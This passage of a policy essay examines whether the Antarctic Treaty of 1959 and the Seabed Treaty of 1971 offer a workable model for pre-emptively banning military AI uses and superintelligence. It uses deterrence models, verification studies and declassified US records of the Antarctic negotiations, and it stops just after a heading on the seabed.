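# Banning weapons from a domain before they arrive: whether the Antarctic and seabed treaties are a workable model for AI

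## What a freeze is and when arms control holds

In arms control, states agree to restrict the weapons they build, own, deploy or use. Most such agreements deal with weapons that armies already have, but a few ban weapons from a place before they arrive. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 closed a continent to military activity, and the Seabed Arms Control Treaty of 1971 kept nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction off the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone. States had put almost no weapons in either place, and both bans have held.

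That record makes the two treaties a natural precedent for restricting dangerous uses of artificial intelligence before they spread. States might try to freeze three things: autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action; the use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons; and superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. The precedent's usefulness depends on why the treaties held and whether the same reasons apply to a technology that is largely software.

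### Freezes, disarmament, limits and rules of use

A freeze is an agreement that keeps a kind of weapon out of a place or a use before any state has deployed it there. It is one form of pre-emptive ban, a legal prohibition that states make before a weapon exists or is widely used. *Seabed Treaty (1971)*, a summary on the website Atomic Archive, groups that treaty with the agreements on Antarctica, outer space and Latin America as attempts to keep nuclear weapons out of "an area hitherto free of them". Freezes vary in breadth. Demilitarization excludes all military activity from a place, while denuclearization excludes only nuclear weapons.

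In Cold War history, a "freeze" often meant a halt at existing levels. SALT I, the US–Soviet agreement of 1972, was a cap of this kind: it froze the construction of new launchers for intercontinental missiles and left the existing ones in service. An Antarctic-style freeze sets the permitted number at zero, and the actual number was already at or near zero when states signed.

Disarmament, by contrast, means lowering military capabilities or banning weapons already deployed, as Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003) define it in *Coming to Terms with Security*, a lexicon for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Such measures take away something that armed forces own and have planned around. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out that a pre-emptive ban is easier in this respect, because no military depends on the weapon yet and no office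 in the defence ministry exists to defend it. They also see a drawback to acting early. Nobody knows how useful the weapon will be, so a cautious government may refuse to give up an advantage it cannot measure.

Limits on numbers let every party keep the weapon but leave them to argue about the quantity. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the warship tonnage of Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75. Such an agreement requires counting and tends to cause resentment over the shares, as it did in Japan, which eventually let the system lapse. Rules of use let states own a weapon but forbid certain ways of fighting with it, and they have a poor record. Early twentieth-century rules tried to confine submarines and bombers to military targets, but states widened their attacks to forbidden targets in wartime. Scharre and Lamberth found that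 complete bans usually outlast such partial rules because each side can see clearly what it expects of the other. A freeze has this clarity in full, since a single weapon in the forbidden place is a breach and no counting is needed.

### The four conditions

The usual explanation for the success of the Antarctic and seabed treaties rests on four conditions. Each becomes a question to put to every case, old or proposed:

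1. Observability: how easily could other states tell, by any means, that someone was breaking the ban?
2. Low military value: how much would a state gain in security or fighting power by breaking it?
3. Few capable states: how many states could build or deploy the banned thing, and did those states join?
4. Low commercial stakes: how much money would the ban cost companies and governments, at the time and later?

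Observability is broader than verification, the set of agreed procedures by which parties check on one another. Verification includes inspections, compulsory reports and the use of national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence) to check a treaty. But a state may also learn of a violation from a defector, a newspaper or a passing ship. A treaty's inspection clauses are therefore not a reliable guide to how hard the activity it covers is to hide.

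The list of conditions is a hypothesis, because it came from treaties that worked, and any two successful treaties share many features that had nothing to do with their success. Three bodies of theory give independent reasons to take the conditions seriously, but they differ on which matters most.

### Wanting a ban and being able to keep it

Scharre and Lamberth, who reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient India to the present, divide the problem into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its "horribleness", meaning cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects, or a threat to political or strategic stability. Feasibility depends on whether the line between permitted and forbidden is clear, whether states can comply, whether they can check on each other, and how many of them must agree.

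Military value matters most in this scheme. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet most states have given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals, because nuclear weapons give a decisive advantage. But military value is not the only factor. Most armies have done without gas even though it remains useful in war, if only because it forces an enemy to fight in masks and protective suits.

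The two authors write that bans on carrying warfare into new domains, such as Antarctica or the moon, succeeded only when a clear focal point existed and the weapons had little military value there. A focal point is a rule so simple that each side can expect the other to settle on it, such as "no gas" rather than "a little gas, in some circumstances." Among the four conditions, a clear line belongs with observability, because observers cannot report a violation unless they can say what counts as one.

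The evidence for that "only when" is weaker than the phrase suggests. Their summary of past attempts lists four treaty bans on deploying weapons in a new place (Antarctica, outer space, the moon and the seabed) and marks all four as successful. It includes no failed ban of this type, and all four cases combined a clear line with low value, so they cannot show which factor made the bans succeed or whether one would have been enough.

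### How low value makes up for weak checks

A small model, which is an illustration and not a measurement of any real treaty, shows how the conditions might substitute for one another. Suppose that a state which cheats gains G if nobody notices and loses L if others catch it. Let p be the chance that they catch it. On average, cheating then yields (1 − p)G − pL. Complying yields zero. The state complies when cheating has a negative yield, and rearranging gives the threshold:

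p > G / (G + L)

If a weapon would be nearly useless in the forbidden place, but exposure would be embarrassing and provoke a response, we might set G = 1 and L = 9. The threshold is then 1/10, so a 10% chance of detection is enough. For a weapon that could decide a war, with G = 90 and L = 10, the threshold is 90/100, so the other parties need a 90% chance of catching the cheat. An occasional overflight might provide a 10% chance of detection, but a 90% chance could require something close to permanent access.

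A treaty can therefore succeed with weak verification if the site it covers has little value. The same inspection rules may fail completely if they are copied into a treaty covering a valuable site.

The other two conditions also fit the model. Commercial profit from the banned activity adds to G. The number of capable states matters because each has its own G and L, and the ban holds only if the most tempted state complies.

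L deserves as much attention as G. It comes from how others will respond, not from the treaty's legal force, which Scharre and Lamberth found to have little or no bearing on success. Bashar al-Assad's government used poison gas against Syrians who could not retaliate in kind. For a ruler in that position, L is close to zero, so the threshold approaches 100% even when the gain is modest.

The model also leaves out the possibility that a state would gain nothing from cheating even if nobody noticed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a possible race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, describes a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only out of fear that the other will. G is then negative when the other side complies, and monitoring serves more to reassure than to deter. This argument depends on both governments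 believing that winning the race would be dangerous for the winner as well. If one of them believes it could win safely, it has the usual incentive to cheat.

### How much checking treaties have had

Weak verification is common. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026), Wan, Tefera and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has access rights and confirms what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, parties may raise concerns with one another but have no binding procedure. The lowest level has no oversight at all, and it is the largest, with nearly 40% of the agreements. Wan and colleagues counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START,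 the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

These figures are a useful but rough base rate. They come from a two-day research event, and the top category seems loosely defined, since it includes the SALT agreements as achievements of independent inspection even though the two superpowers checked those agreements with their own satellites. The 40% is also the share of agreements without oversight, not the share that failed. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas had no formal verification, yet Scharre and Lamberth count both as largely successful.

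*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same event, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, using factors such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections start automatically. START I, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, scored highest at 58.69. The Antarctic Treaty scored 17.35 and the Seabed Treaty 13.82. The weights are subjective, so the exact numbers mean little, but the gap is too wide to be an accident of weighting. Both freezes held with thin formal checks, as one would expect from the model when G is small. The study also found that treaties among many states have weaker verification than two-party treaties on equally dangerous weapons, which is another reason the number of capable states matters.

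Treaties with weak verification do not always hold so well. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal verification either, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls it notoriously violated. The convention scored 18.82 in the Uppsala ranking, slightly above the Antarctic Treaty, but a laboratory that grows pathogens is much easier to hide than a military base on an ice sheet. The same paper notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand "challenge inspections" of a suspect site, but nobody has ever carried one out. A verification score measures a treaty's written provisions, which may differ greatly from what the parties can detect or are willing to do.

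### Why states do not simply inspect more

States often refuse inspections that would make violations easier to detect, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why. Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles can also learn how well the base is defended, what else it contains and how best to attack it. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to assure the monitoring side that the other is complying, but not so much that the monitoring side would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal.

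Their formal model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period the first state can spend k on a secret arms programme, which succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state notices the attempt with probability τ. The deal saves both sides the cost of an arms race or a war, and S is the value of that saving. The first state will comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

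where W is what it could expect from a conflict once newly armed, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from cheating. The state forfeits the benefits of the deal if its programme succeeds, since everyone then knows, or if the programme fails and the other side notices. The right side is the expected prize minus the cost of the programme. This is the same comparison as in the simpler model, with the success of cheating now uncertain as well.

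Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that if openness carried no military risk, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. But openness can be dangerous, and that danger limits τ, the level of monitoring. No deal exists when the minimum monitoring that assures one side is more than the maximum that is safe for the other.

Iraq is the starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of exposing weaknesses, and naval limits succeeded because spies could watch the building of large warships without any inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could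 monitor by itself. The arms races in these three settings make up almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, which shows how much the problem matters but not how often it was decisive, since the settings were selected and the study covers only some of the negotiations in each.

The theory has two opposing implications for freezes. An empty place holds few secrets, so inspecting it poses little risk to anyone, which favours acting early, before bases and equipment accumulate. But a limit of zero can require more monitoring than a higher one. Coe and Vaynman observe that holding a state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because a few hidden warheads change the balance far more when the other side has none. A freeze therefore needs very good detection if the banned thing is powerful, but not if it is nearly useless in that place.

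### Which technologies lend themselves to control

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace the conflict between detection and secrecy to the technology. Nearly every weapon shares technology with civilian products, and they argue that two features of this overlap matter. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. When it is low, a state's violations can look like civilian activity, so its rivals need closer inspection to detect them. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. When it is high, an inspector who comes to check one item also sees much else, so inspection is more dangerous to the host.

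The paper applies these tests to 24 weapons technologies since the industrial revolution. Some changed character over time, so there are 29 episodes, which fall into four groups.

| | Narrow use | Wide use across army and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | Few barriers. Two episodes: satellites before 1970, long-range rockets after it | Secrecy is the main obstacle. Sixteen episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery |
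| Military use hard to tell apart | Detection is the main obstacle. Six episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology | The "dead zone". Five episodes: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology after 1970 |

Long-range rockets are an example of the easy group. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a halt to missile deployment, partly because Soviet space launchers and missiles used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American analysts could tell them apart in satellite images, the United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

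Warships and aircraft are also easy to recognise, but they are widespread, and inspecting them reveals a lot about a country's forces. States coped by relying on their own intelligence or by confining inspectors to agreed places and times. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and only an inspector inside can tell which it is doing. States accepted such inspectors because a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's forces.

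In the dead zone, checking compliance requires deep access, and that access reveals too much. States reached agreement on almost none of the technologies in this group. The one exception was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification provisions. The superpowers held several rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons without reaching an agreement. A technology can also move into the dead zone, as space technology did. When states agreed in 1967 to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, satellites were few, specialised and easy to identify. A decade later, both armies and businesses used them, and their purposes were much harder to determine.

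Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and conclude that attempts to control its military applications face insurmountable challenges. They argue that the differences between military and civilian systems will be hidden in their code, and that states will refuse to reveal this code because it is used so widely in their economies and armed forces.

This is a forecast by analogy, since AI is not among the 24 technologies. The study covers only weapons and the platforms that carry them, not technologies that merely enable or improve weapons. In a quick coding of some excluded examples, the researchers rated semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely integrated. But they didn't count such cases as support for the theory, because states had so little reason to limit those technologies. The evidence for the dead zone is five episodes, which the researchers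 who proposed the theory coded themselves.

Other researchers think the two features can be changed by design. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports Baker's argument that verification may be manageable if states monitor chips instead of software, and Hickey's argument that engineers should build visible differences between permitted and restricted systems. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips with built-in mechanisms that could prove, for example, that a military system is configured only for defence, without exposing everything else about it. If that worked, it would ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. But rival governments would have to trust the chips, and persuading them to do so is another verification problem.

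Scharre and Lamberth accept much of the pessimism about controlling AI as a whole. A missile with advanced software can look identical to one without it, and a state could install forbidden code as soon as the inspectors had left. They write that "no AI" would be like a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. But states of that era agreed on rules for particular products of industry, such as gas shells and exploding bullets, and some of those rules held. On this view, we have to ask the four questions about each use of AI separately, because a narrow use may be easier to see, or less valuable, than the technology in general. Vaynman and Volpe see less room for agreement, but suggest that states could regulate how systems behave instead of who possesses them. They acknowledge that others could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

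## Antarctica: the treaty of 1959

The Antarctic Treaty is a good first test of the four conditions because the United States has declassified many of the papers in which its officials argued about what the continent was worth. The papers show what the United States thought it was giving up and why its military chiefs disliked the treaty.

### Seven claims and a few shots

By the mid-twentieth century, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica: Britain, France, Norway, Australia, New Zealand, Argentina and Chile. Three of the claims overlapped on the peninsula that points toward South America. TIME noted in 1959 that the British called it Graham Land, the Chileans O'Higgins Land and the Argentines San Martín Land. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none, but each reserved the right to make one later.

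International law was unclear about what a state had to do to own an uninhabited continent. *The Eisenhower Administration's Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959* (Dobransky, 2014) reports that many officials and lawyers believed a claimant had to keep demonstrating its sovereignty. Every hut, flag and supply ship therefore counted as evidence, which gave rival states a reason to keep coming and to obstruct each other.

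Some countries sent armed forces to Antarctica before the treaty. Britain set up permanent bases in 1944 in a secret naval operation, partly to counter Argentina. In the southern summer of 1946–47 the US Navy sent about 4,700 men and 13 ships on Operation Highjump, in part to train for war in polar conditions. In February 1952 an Argentine party at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British survey team trying to land, and a year later British marines dismantled Argentine and Chilean huts on Deception Island. These clashes happened even though the three countries had promised one another since 1949 not to send warships south of 60° S, apart from routine voyages.

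Armed forces had reached Antarctica before 1959, and some of its stations belonged to them, but nobody had built fortifications or deployed heavy weapons. The treaty froze military activity at a very low level, which is slightly different from keeping it out.

In 1948 the United States tried and failed to interest the claimants in some form of international administration. Chile's Julio Escudero responded with a more modest proposal, that everyone keep their claims but stop enforcing them, and little came of it for a decade.

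The International Geophysical Year, a worldwide scientific research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958, reopened the question. Twelve countries took part in its Antarctic work: the seven claimants, the two superpowers, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. When the Soviet Union announced its expedition in 1955, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, warned that the Soviets would never leave once they had landed. Australia's ambassador told American officials that his country could not risk having hostile forces within aircraft range. The CIA's secret estimate *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (February 1958) counted five Soviet bases, with a sixth on the way, all in the sector Australia claimed.

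### What Washington thought the ice was worth

From 1954 onward, American policy was that Antarctica had "little or no present economic value and only remote strategic significance", in the words of a National Security Council paper that Dobransky quotes. The paper added that new knowledge or technology might make the continent much more important. For the next four years, officials argued mostly about when to announce a territorial claim. In *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*, Boggs (1957) sent the council's planners a draft policy that gave 1 January 1959 as a tentative date. The draft singled out one area, the disputed peninsula and the strait between it and Cape Horn, as strategically important by Antarctic standards.

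The US government did not want to spend much on holding Antarctica. *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (June 1957), published in Foreign Relations of the United States, records that Eisenhower thought the country would probably need no permanent stations after the research year, and that his defence secretary complained about the cost of the policy. These remarks are better evidence of low military value than the wording of policy papers, since a government that expected to need bases would have budgeted for them.

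American intelligence thought the Soviets saw the continent in much the same way. The CIA found no evidence of Soviet military interest beyond the possible use of scientific data, and judged missile tests, submarine bases and military airfields all unlikely. It was guessing about a secretive government, but the intelligence branches of the army, navy and air force agreed, and they had reason to exaggerate the threat if they wanted bases of their own.

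Musto (2019), in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, gives more weight to fear. He writes that the United States led the negotiations partly because it worried that the Soviet Union might soon deploy nuclear weapons in Antarctica. The two accounts are compatible if officials distinguished what they expected from what they wanted to insure against, and the argument of early 1958 suggests that they did.

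### Why the Joint Chiefs objected

By January 1958 the State Department had begun to favour an international regime that would include the Soviet Union and keep armed forces out. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, was the plan's most persistent critic. The navy had spent heavily at McMurdo, its main Antarctic base, which stood in the sector New Zealand claimed. Burke feared that the United States was "building a house on someone else's lot" (*Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1958).

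Foreign Relations of the United States' *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records a second meeting of the same officials two weeks later. Burke complained that the Americans kept their agreements and the Soviets did not. He also pointed out that anyone could quickly turn a civilian airfield to military use. Paul Daniels, the State Department's adviser on Antarctica, replied that the Soviets would probably stay anyway, and that a shared regime would make it easier to see what they were doing.

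The dispute reached the president on 6 March. The minutes of the National Security Council (1958) show that the Joint Chiefs wanted to exclude the Soviet Union from any say in running Antarctica and to claim as much territory as possible at once. They also feared that Moscow would turn the scheme into propaganda and propose it for other parts of the world, but they did not argue that the United States needed bases in Antarctica.

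Eisenhower said Burke had not dealt with the possibility of a Soviet base, which the United States could remove only by force. Dobransky writes that Burke had no response, but according to the minutes, Burke replied that he doubted bases in the Antarctic were practicable. This was an awkward reply for an opponent of the treaty, because it meant the navy would lose nothing under the ban.

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that he had at first shared the Chiefs' wish to exclude the Soviets, but saw no way to do it. He said everyone agreed that Antarctica was unlikely to have a military use in the near future. But he added that nobody had thought much of Alaska when the United States bought it, and that the continent might matter in 25 years. Scharre and Lamberth argue that uncertainty about a weapon's future value can make governments unwilling to ban it early. In Antarctica that uncertainty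 helped the treaty, because the Americans had no plans that a ban would disrupt, and their worry about what the Soviets might one day do there outweighed their interest in using the continent themselves.

Donald Quarles, the acting defence secretary, objected that the right time to conclude an agreement was when the parties meant to enforce it, not years earlier. That objection applies to any freeze. He also warned that most of the cost of enforcement would fall on the United States. Dulles answered that the cost would also come decades later, if at all. Eisenhower approved the policy but predicted a very tough inspection problem.

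### Getting all twelve to sign

On 3 May 1958 Eisenhower invited the eleven other countries to negotiate. Their diplomats held preparatory talks in Washington for more than a year. The formal conference opened on 15 October 1959, and the twelve countries signed the treaty on 1 December.

The order of events mattered. The CIA expected that the Soviet Union would probably attend a conference if the United States had not claimed territory first, would insist on equal status, and would ignore any regime set up without it. The Joint Chiefs' plan would therefore have produced an agreement among friendly states that did not bind the Soviet Union, the state that worried them most.

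In 1959 few states were capable of operating in Antarctica. Only a handful of governments could supply a base on the ice, and all of them signed. But a small number of capable states helps only if all of them are included, and the Americans came close to deliberately excluding one. It was also easy for other countries to join later, and the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty lists 46 that have done so. Of the 58 parties, 29 have a vote. These are the twelve original signatories and seventeen later members that earned a vote by doing substantial research in Antarctica.

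### What the treaty requires

*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), reprinted by the American non-profit NTI, has only fourteen articles, and four of them contain most of what the parties agreed to.

Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes. It prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as bases and fortifications, manoeuvres, and tests of any type of weapon. Its second paragraph lets states use military personnel and equipment for research or other peaceful work. The United States needed this exception because its navy ran the supply flights and ships. For the same reason, officials at the January meeting had preferred the word "non-militarization" to "demilitarization".

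Article I therefore permits or bans an activity according to its purpose. A navy transport may land on an ice runway with food and instruments, but bombers may not practise on it. This test is fairly easy to apply to a missile battery or a fort, which has no peaceful purpose, but, as Burke saw, it is harder to apply to an airfield.

Article IV sets aside the dispute over territory without settling it. A state that signs does not give up a claim, weaken its grounds for a future one, or change its position on other states' claims. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one. These terms are close to what Escudero proposed in 1948.

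Besides avoiding an argument, the article made a military presence worthless as evidence of ownership. Before 1959, an armed expedition could strengthen a state's legal case. In the simple model of cheating, this change lowered G, the gain from breaking the ban. The usual list of four conditions treats low value as given, but the negotiators created part of it in Antarctica.

Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Article I already rules out weapons tests, so the delegates were arguing about explosions for civil purposes. Phleger reported to Washington in November 1959, in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, that Australia and Argentina had proposed allowing "non-military" explosions after notice and consultation. The Soviet Union wanted to forbid them entirely, because an exception would undermine Article I and complicate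 inspection. This was reasonable, since a state can learn about bombs from a nuclear explosion whatever its stated purpose. Chile wanted a ban on all nuclear testing, New Zealand listed complete prohibition as the first of its four preferences, and Argentina accepted the weaker wording only as a fallback. Musto credits Argentina with doing more than any other delegation to secure the full ban.

The minutes of the 1958 meetings record nobody in Washington asking for a right to test nuclear weapons in Antarctica, and the Joint Chiefs did not raise it in their objections. Some governments nevertheless suspected that the United States wanted to keep such a right. India worried that Antarctica might become a test site, and many Chileans feared that American research was a first step toward one. The United States did have a motive to keep the option of civil nuclear explosions open, because it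 had begun Project Plowshare in 1957 to find peaceful uses for them, but Phleger's memorandum does not give the American position on the question.

Article VII lets any party with a vote appoint its own nationals as observers to carry out inspections, and requires it to give the other parties their names. The observers may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time, and the inspecting state needs neither evidence of a breach nor anyone's permission. Every station, installation and piece of equipment must be open to them, as must ships and aircraft at points where they load or unload. Voting parties may also inspect from the air. Every party must give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring.

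The treaty bans military bases south of 60° S, but Article VI leaves rights on the high seas in that area untouched. A submarine carrying nuclear missiles may therefore pass through the Southern Ocean.

The treaty has no expiry date, although TIME reported in 1959 that it guaranteed peace for 34 years. The figure seems to come from the exit procedure in Article XII. After thirty years, any voting party may call a conference to review the treaty, though none has done so. If a conference approves an amendment that has not taken effect two years later, a party may give notice to leave, and its withdrawal takes effect two years after that.

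### Sixty inspections in sixty years

New Zealand made the first inspection in 1963, at two American stations. The United States followed in 1964 and visited two Soviet stations. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 60 inspections between 1961 and February 2020, or about one a year. The United States made 17 of them. Britain made only eight but visited 138 sites, more than any other country.

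The leader of the 2020 American inspection team wrote the CSIS study, so its account is well informed but not disinterested. The team inspected five sites, including a station China was building on Inexpressible Island, and gave the first station about 36 hours' warning. It had access to every part of the stations and found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. Military personnel were present at the Italian and South Korean stations, as Article I allows. Australian inspectors reported a high level of compliance in the same season, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections*.

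Inspection coverage is much thinner than Article VII suggests. Argentina and Chile have made all their inspections inside the areas they claim. The Australian inspection of Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station, was the first on the ground there since 1983. Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, say that some facilities have never been inspected, mainly because of cost and weather, and that staff at most stations know in advance that inspectors are coming. They also note that some scholars doubt whether inspectors can recognise equipment with both civilian and military uses.

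Advance notice works no better. CSIS found that only 10 of the 29 voting parties had filed their annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed nothing between 2017 and 2022. Hardly any parties report their military personnel and equipment, although the treaty specifically requires it. This neglect may help explain why the Uppsala researchers gave the treaty's verification a low score, as may the fact that no party has to use its right to inspect anywhere at any time.

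Violations of the ban would probably have been easy to detect, at least for the weapons that worried people in 1959. A missile or bomber base would have needed several summers of construction, with ships bringing fuel and concrete through a few known landing places. Foreign scientists were often nearby, since Article III encourages countries to exchange staff between stations.

The inspections themselves prove less, because sixty visits that found no breach are as consistent with nobody having wanted to cheat as with effective deterrence. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told the first American inspectors to remember that all the countries in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative. A government that seriously suspected a hidden base would have written different instructions. His were sensible for practising inspection, and Phleger told the Senate that such practice was one of the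 benefits.

### The minerals nobody mentioned

The treaty does not mention minerals, although in early 1958 the Americans had considered a regime that would also regulate the development of natural resources. To decide who could license a mine, the parties would have had to decide who owned the ground, which Article IV was meant to avoid.

The negotiators could leave mining out of the treaty because nobody expected to mine soon. When Eisenhower asked in 1956 what the United States would gain from a claim, the head of the National Science Foundation admitted that very little was known about the continent's resources. The CIA likewise thought economic interests would not be an important factor in Soviet decisions. Whaling was the one industry making money in Antarctica, and the Soviet fleet had taken part since 1946. But whalers worked at sea, where Article VI left existing rights unchanged,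 which is partly why the treaty's commercial stakes were low.

Interest in minerals grew after the oil shock of 1973. The parties agreed in 1977 to hold off on mining while they looked for a common policy, and from 1982 to 1988 they negotiated a convention that would have allowed it under licence, subject to environmental checks. They adopted the convention in Wellington in June 1988, but it could not take effect without the countries that claimed territory. In 1989 Australia and France refused to join and called for a ban on mining. Two accidents that year, the sinking of an Argentine supply ship off the Antarctic Peninsula and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, had strengthened the environmental case for a ban.

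The result was the Madrid Protocol of 1991, in force since 1998. It prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, though people often say it ends in 2048. From that year, any voting party may call a conference to review it, but the parties cannot lift the ban unless binding rules on mining are ready to replace it.

This episode supports the condition of low commercial stakes, but it is also a warning, because the mere prospect of oil led governments to spend six years writing rules for extraction, though nobody had found a deposit worth working. They chose to ban mining instead after two claimants changed their minds, when no company had a mine there to lose. Dobransky expects the whole system to end or change greatly if states decide to claim territory for its resources. He bases this on American policy papers from the 1950s,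 which did treat the treaty as a way to postpone a claim. Those papers predate the mining ban by more than thirty years, so they are weak evidence of what a government would do now, but the ban has not yet been tested by the discovery of a profitable deposit.

### Did the treaty restrain anyone?

The record mostly suggests that the superpowers had little interest in putting weapons in Antarctica. The Americans did not want bases there, thought the Soviets did not want them either, and heard from their own leading sceptic that such bases were hardly practicable. Bases became even less useful once both sides had intercontinental missiles and missile submarines, because neither then needed a launch site there. By 1983, when Dulles's 25 years were up, Antarctica had not become another Alaska.

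Territorial rivalry, by contrast, eased. The United States had planned to announce a claim after the research year, but gave up the idea. The three countries that had been pulling down each other's huts stopped doing so. In 1982 Britain and Argentina went to war over the Falkland Islands and South Georgia, and British forces also removed an Argentine station from Southern Thule, an island at about 59° S. But neither side fought south of 60° S, where both had bases and still claimed the same land. The cold and the land's low value may explain some of that restraint, but the land was worth just as little in 1952, when the Argentines fired their machine gun.

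The treaty also cost at least one government money. The US Navy legally ran a small nuclear reactor at McMurdo from 1962 to 1972. When the Navy closed the plant, Article V prevented it from burying the waste on site, so it shipped the reactor and thousands of tonnes of contaminated soil and rock back to the United States.

The treaty seems to have restrained a real but minor contest among the claimants and protected the superpowers against a rivalry that neither was yet pursuing. That protection was still useful, because suspicion can start an arms race even over territory of little value. Under the treaty, each government could stop wondering whether the other's research station was the beginning of a military presence.

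### The other pole

Musto found that the Eisenhower administration at first liked the idea of arms control in Antarctica because it would not influence disarmament talks elsewhere. Other delegations wanted the treaty to set a precedent, and Argentina's celebrated it as a historic one. Phleger came to agree and told Congress that the treaty was a precedent for disarmament and for the law of space. Later negotiators borrowed its language for outer space and cited it as a model for the ocean floor. But *Antarctic arms control as past precedent (2019)*, Musto's longer study, concludes that regional differences limited how much they could copy. The Latin American diplomats who created a nuclear-free zone in 1967 dismissed the Antarctic example because it banned weapons in a land "of eternal snow", while their own treaty covered a populated region.

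The Arctic has no such treaty. At the January 1958 meeting, General Thomas White of the US Air Force suggested looking at policy for both regions together, for consistency, but governments treated them very differently. On 2 May 1958 the Soviet Union vetoed an American proposal in the UN Security Council for an inspection zone in the Arctic to guard against surprise attack. Eisenhower sent out his Antarctic invitations the next day. Within nineteen months the Soviets had accepted inspection anywhere in Antarctica at any time, a broader scheme than the one they had refused in the Arctic.

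Coe and Vaynman's theory of inspection would predict this. Soviet stations in Antarctica held few military secrets, but the Arctic held many, because the shortest route for bombers and missiles between the superpowers runs across it. Both sides had built airfields and radar stations there, and the Soviet Union was testing nuclear weapons on the islands of Novaya Zemlya. Inspectors in the Arctic would have seen the defences of the Soviet homeland.

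Musto thinks the Antarctic model still fits the Arctic badly. Russia and the United States own parts of the region, their nuclear submarines have patrolled it for decades, and melting ice is opening shipping lanes and access to oil and gas. The Arctic Council, where the region's governments meet, is not allowed to discuss military matters. In 2008 the five states bordering the Arctic Ocean declared that they saw no need for a new comprehensive legal regime.

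The comparison with the Arctic rules out climate and remoteness as the explanation for Antarctica's success. It also shows that having few capable states is not enough, because the Arctic had fewer than Antarctica. But the Arctic was more valuable, already armed and partly superpower territory, so the comparison cannot establish which of these differences was decisive.

In the Arctic, the Svalbard Treaty of 1920 gave Norway sovereignty over the Svalbard archipelago and prohibited naval bases, fortifications and any warlike use of the islands. During the Second World War, both sides wanted weather reports from Svalbard because Allied convoys were sailing to northern Russia. Germany set up weather stations on the islands, the Allies put in a garrison, and in 1943 German warships shelled the settlements.

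## The seabed: the treaty of 1971

The ocean floor covers about two-thirds of the earth's surface. When governments began to discuss keeping weapons off it in 1967, the US Navy had been installing equipment there for more than fifteen years. The treaty they signed in 1971 allowed that equipment to stay. It banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological and radiological arms), which no state was known to have put on the seabed.

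### Listening for submarines

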